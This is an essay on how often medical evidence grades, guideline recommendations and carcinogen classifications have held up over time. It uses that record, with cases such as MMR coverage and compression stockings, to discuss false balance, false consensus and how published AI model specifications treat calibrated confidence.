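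These figures don't mean that a very-low-certainty claim has a 75% chance of being true. A small, imprecise trial often finds no significant difference, and adding another small trial usually leaves that result unchanged. This doesn't show that the treatment doesn't work. An updated review normally includes the trials from the original one, so some stability is automatic. If all the trials share a flaw, the result can stay the same across updates and still be wrong.

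The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects estimates?*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues counted an estimate as stable only if the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, changed by no more than about 5%. By that standard, 53% of high-certainty estimates were stable, compared with 25% of the others. So a model can be fairly confident that a treatment with high-certainty evidence works, but should be less confident about how well it works.

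An earlier study was less favourable to the grades. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015) took 50 sets of trials that Cochrane reviewers had graded as high-certainty. They reconstructed the evidence as it stood at earlier points, such as after the first four trials, and produced 160 partial sets. Pairs of professional reviewers graded each partial set without knowing the final result. The researchers then checked whether the early estimate was close to the final one.

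In a survey, experts expected at least 86% of results graded "high" to stay stable, but only 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected at most 33% of results with the lowest grade, "insufficient", to stay stable, but 54% did by the strictest definition. The grades barely separated stable results from unstable ones, with an AUROC of about 0.57.

Only 17 of the partial sets in that study received a "high" grade, so the true rate for that grade could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to almost 90%. The study also included only questions that later trials had answered well enough to earn a high grade. It left out questions on which the trials kept contradicting each other, which probably made the low grades look more stable than they are.

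The reviewers also disagreed with each other quite often. Agreement between paired reviewers was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, so a model's confidence that differs from a grade by one step may simply match the grade a second reviewer would have given.

### Reversed medical practices

Doctors sometimes adopt a treatment widely before a good trial shows that it is no better than what came before. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 such reversals among 3,017 trials. Only 1,644 of the trials tested an established practice, and about 24% of those ended in a reversal. Counting only the 209 reversals that systematic reviews confirmed lowers the rate to 13%.

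Other counts of reversals vary widely. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 that tested standard care, 40% reversed it and 38% reaffirmed it, HealthDay reported. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals (13%) among 495 trials of established practices in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

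None of these figures measures the share of all medical practice that is wrong. Researchers tend to run trials on practices they already doubt, not on settled ones such as giving insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results.

Reversals are also poor evidence about high grades, because a practice can be common without strong evidence behind it. Tayebi Arasteh's dataset of medical claims treats reversed practices as strongly supported, but many of them had never had a good trial. Cardiology guidelines record the evidence behind each recommendation, so recommendations based on trials can be compared with those based on opinion. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of a 2014 study by Neuman and colleagues, about 80% of 619 recommendations in the strongest class survived into the next version of the guideline, compared with about 90% of those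 based on several trials. Recommendations based only on expert opinion were among the most likely to be dropped, weakened or reversed.

A reversal can be premature. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list mammograms for women in their forties as a reversed practice, because a trial of 160,921 women found no significant reduction in deaths from breast cancer. The estimate was 17% fewer deaths, with a range from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the trial was compatible with a substantial benefit. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force gave a B grade to screening every two years from the age of 40. A model that had switched from "screening works" to "screening doesn't work" after the trial would have been overconfident both times.

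### Reclassified carcinogens

IARC has raised the grades of some agents and lowered others. At its 2024 meeting, it moved acrylonitrile from Group 2B to Group 1 and put talc in Group 2A. It had earlier lowered glass wool, a type of insulation, from Group 2B to Group 3, and it later did the same with coffee. Freund (2005) discusses glass wool in a letter about *Listing Occupational Carcinogens*.

The review that prompted the letter, *Listing Occupational Carcinogens*, looked back from 2004 at substances and jobs that IARC by then considered definite causes of cancer. Experts had recognised half of them by 1964, and nearly 90% counted as definite or probable in 1987. This suggests the strongest grades seldom come as a surprise, but it doesn't show how often a "probable" grade (Group 2A) turns out to be right. The review started from agents that ended up as definite, so it would give the same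 90% even if most of the other agents in Group 2A had turned out to be harmless. Measuring the reliability of Group 2A would require following every agent that was in it in 1987.

Even that would be biased if researchers followed only the agents that IARC reviewed again, since IARC usually repeats a review because new evidence has appeared. IARC itself attaches no probability to the label "probably carcinogenic", which has "no quantitative significance" according to the definitions reprinted in *IARC Monographs*, a review of the programme's first 40 years.

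### What probability has each grade earned?

The table gives a rough chance that a conclusion will survive the next update or trial:

| Grade or status | Record | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE high | 27 of 29 unchanged; 12 or 13 of 17 in the older study | About 90%, possibly lower |
| GRADE moderate | 34 of 45 unchanged | About 75% |
| GRADE low or very low | 52 of 76 unchanged | About 70% |
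| Strongest cardiology recommendations, several trials | About 90% kept | About 90% |
| Strongest cardiology recommendations, all | About 80% kept | About 80% |
| Established practice that researchers chose to test | 13% to 40% reversed | 60% to 87% |
| IARC Groups 1 and 2A | No forward count | Unknown |

Averaged over many findings, a "high certainty" grade in medicine has warranted about 90% confidence, not 99%. That average is a sensible starting point for a typical high-certainty finding when the model knows nothing else about it. But a model shouldn't lower its confidence that smoking causes lung cancer to 90%, because the evidence for that goes far beyond what a high grade requires.

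A model has good reason to depart from that starting point if an important study appeared after the panel met, if another panel reached a different verdict, or if the user's question differs from the one the panel graded. A general feeling that the experts are overconfident isn't enough, because the record already reflects their average overconfidence.

### False balance and false consensus

False balance means presenting a settled matter as open. In 1998 a study of 12 children by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Much larger studies found no link, but for several years British news reports often presented Wakefield's claim beside the view of vaccine experts as though the two had similar support. Over that period, vaccination among two-year-olds in England fell from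 about 92% to about 80%. A model that answers "some researchers believe the vaccine causes autism, while others disagree" makes the same mistake, even though both halves are true.

False consensus means presenting an open matter as settled. National stroke guidelines used to recommend thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, although hardly anyone had tested them in people who had just had a stroke. A 2009 trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, one of the reversals listed by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, found clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse effects were more common with stockings (5% against 1%). Before the trial, a model that told a doctor "stockings prevent clots after a stroke" would have misled the doctor even though its answer matched the guidelines.

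A simple rule against one of these errors tends to cause the other. A model told always to mention dissent will give Wakefield too much space, and one told always to state the official position won't mention that trials on stockings are missing. The model has to weigh the evidence behind the dissent or the consensus. Wakefield's claim rested on 12 children and was contradicted by large studies, while the consensus on stockings rested on evidence from other kinds of patients.

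### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. An August 18, 2026, update to OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section on being clear about their limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, whose rules Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, already included the rules "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view". Under "Express uncertainty", a confident right answer is best, a confident wrong answer is worst, and hedged answers fall in between. Under "Assume an objective point of view", models should rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions and describe the significant views on disputed ones.

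Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. On disputed political and moral questions, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer its own opinion, but where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly.

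| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Hedge when the answer may be wrong | Match confidence to the evidence, even against official bodies |
| Established facts | Rely on reliable sources | State them plainly |
| Disputed questions | Describe the significant views | Give balanced information and usually hold back opinions |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would lead a model to much the same answers on vaccines and the minimum wage, but could lead to different answers on the stockings. Before 2009, a model following OpenAI's rules would most naturally have reported the guidelines, which were a reliable source, though it could have added a hedge. Under Anthropic's rule on calibration, a model has more explicit permission to say that the evidence was weaker than the guidelines implied. It also has more opportunity to be wrong, for the same reasons that favour deferring to experts.

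An older OpenAI rule would have made a bigger difference. The 2024 Model Spec had a default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the recommended reply states the scientific consensus and then lets the matter drop. But a model following Anthropic's current rule would have no reason to soften its answer.

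Neither company defines how much agreement makes a question settled or how much dissent makes it disputed. The model has to judge that itself, and models are not yet good at it. Even when rules are written down, models may not follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), an automated audit of 16 models from six developers, found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers.

### Giving two statements

A model can report both the experts' grade and its own estimate, and explain any difference. If a doctor had asked about stockings for stroke patients in 2008, it might have written: "National guidelines recommend them. I'd put the chance that they prevent clots after a stroke at about 60%, because the evidence comes mostly from surgical patients." The doctor would then know the official advice and why it might be wrong, and could check both.

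Current models can at least roughly separate expert opinion from their own position, since they reply differently when users ask for one or the other. Stating the two separately also makes scoring easier, because an evaluator can check the model's report of expert opinion against the published grade today and its own position against later evidence.

However, readers may confuse the experts' grade with the model's own estimate. Most lay readers misjudged the IPCC's likelihood terms even with the numbers printed alongside, and a second number gives them more to mix up. Some may average the two, remember the model's 60% as the guideline's, or pick whichever they prefer. On a settled question, simply adding the model's estimate can create false balance, because "Health agencies say the vaccine is safe, and my own estimate is 97%" sounds like a disagreement.

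The objection is a good reason to use two statements sparingly. If the model has no specific reason to differ from the panel, or the difference is too small to affect what the user does, it should report the grade alone, with its date if it is old. Otherwise, it should give the grade first, then its reason for differing, then its own number, so that a reader who forgets the number still knows what the doubt is about.

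Developers could also record each estimate and score it when the panel next updates its review, which would make departures easier to audit. For moderate-certainty findings, the baseline is a constant 76% forecast that the result will stay the same, which would have a Brier score of about 0.18. A lower score would justify letting the model depart from the grade to some extent, but a model with a higher score should go back to reporting the grade. The wait could be long, since the updates that Djulbegovic and colleagues studied were spread over more than five years. Testing a model on old reviews would be quicker, but the model may have seen the updates in training.
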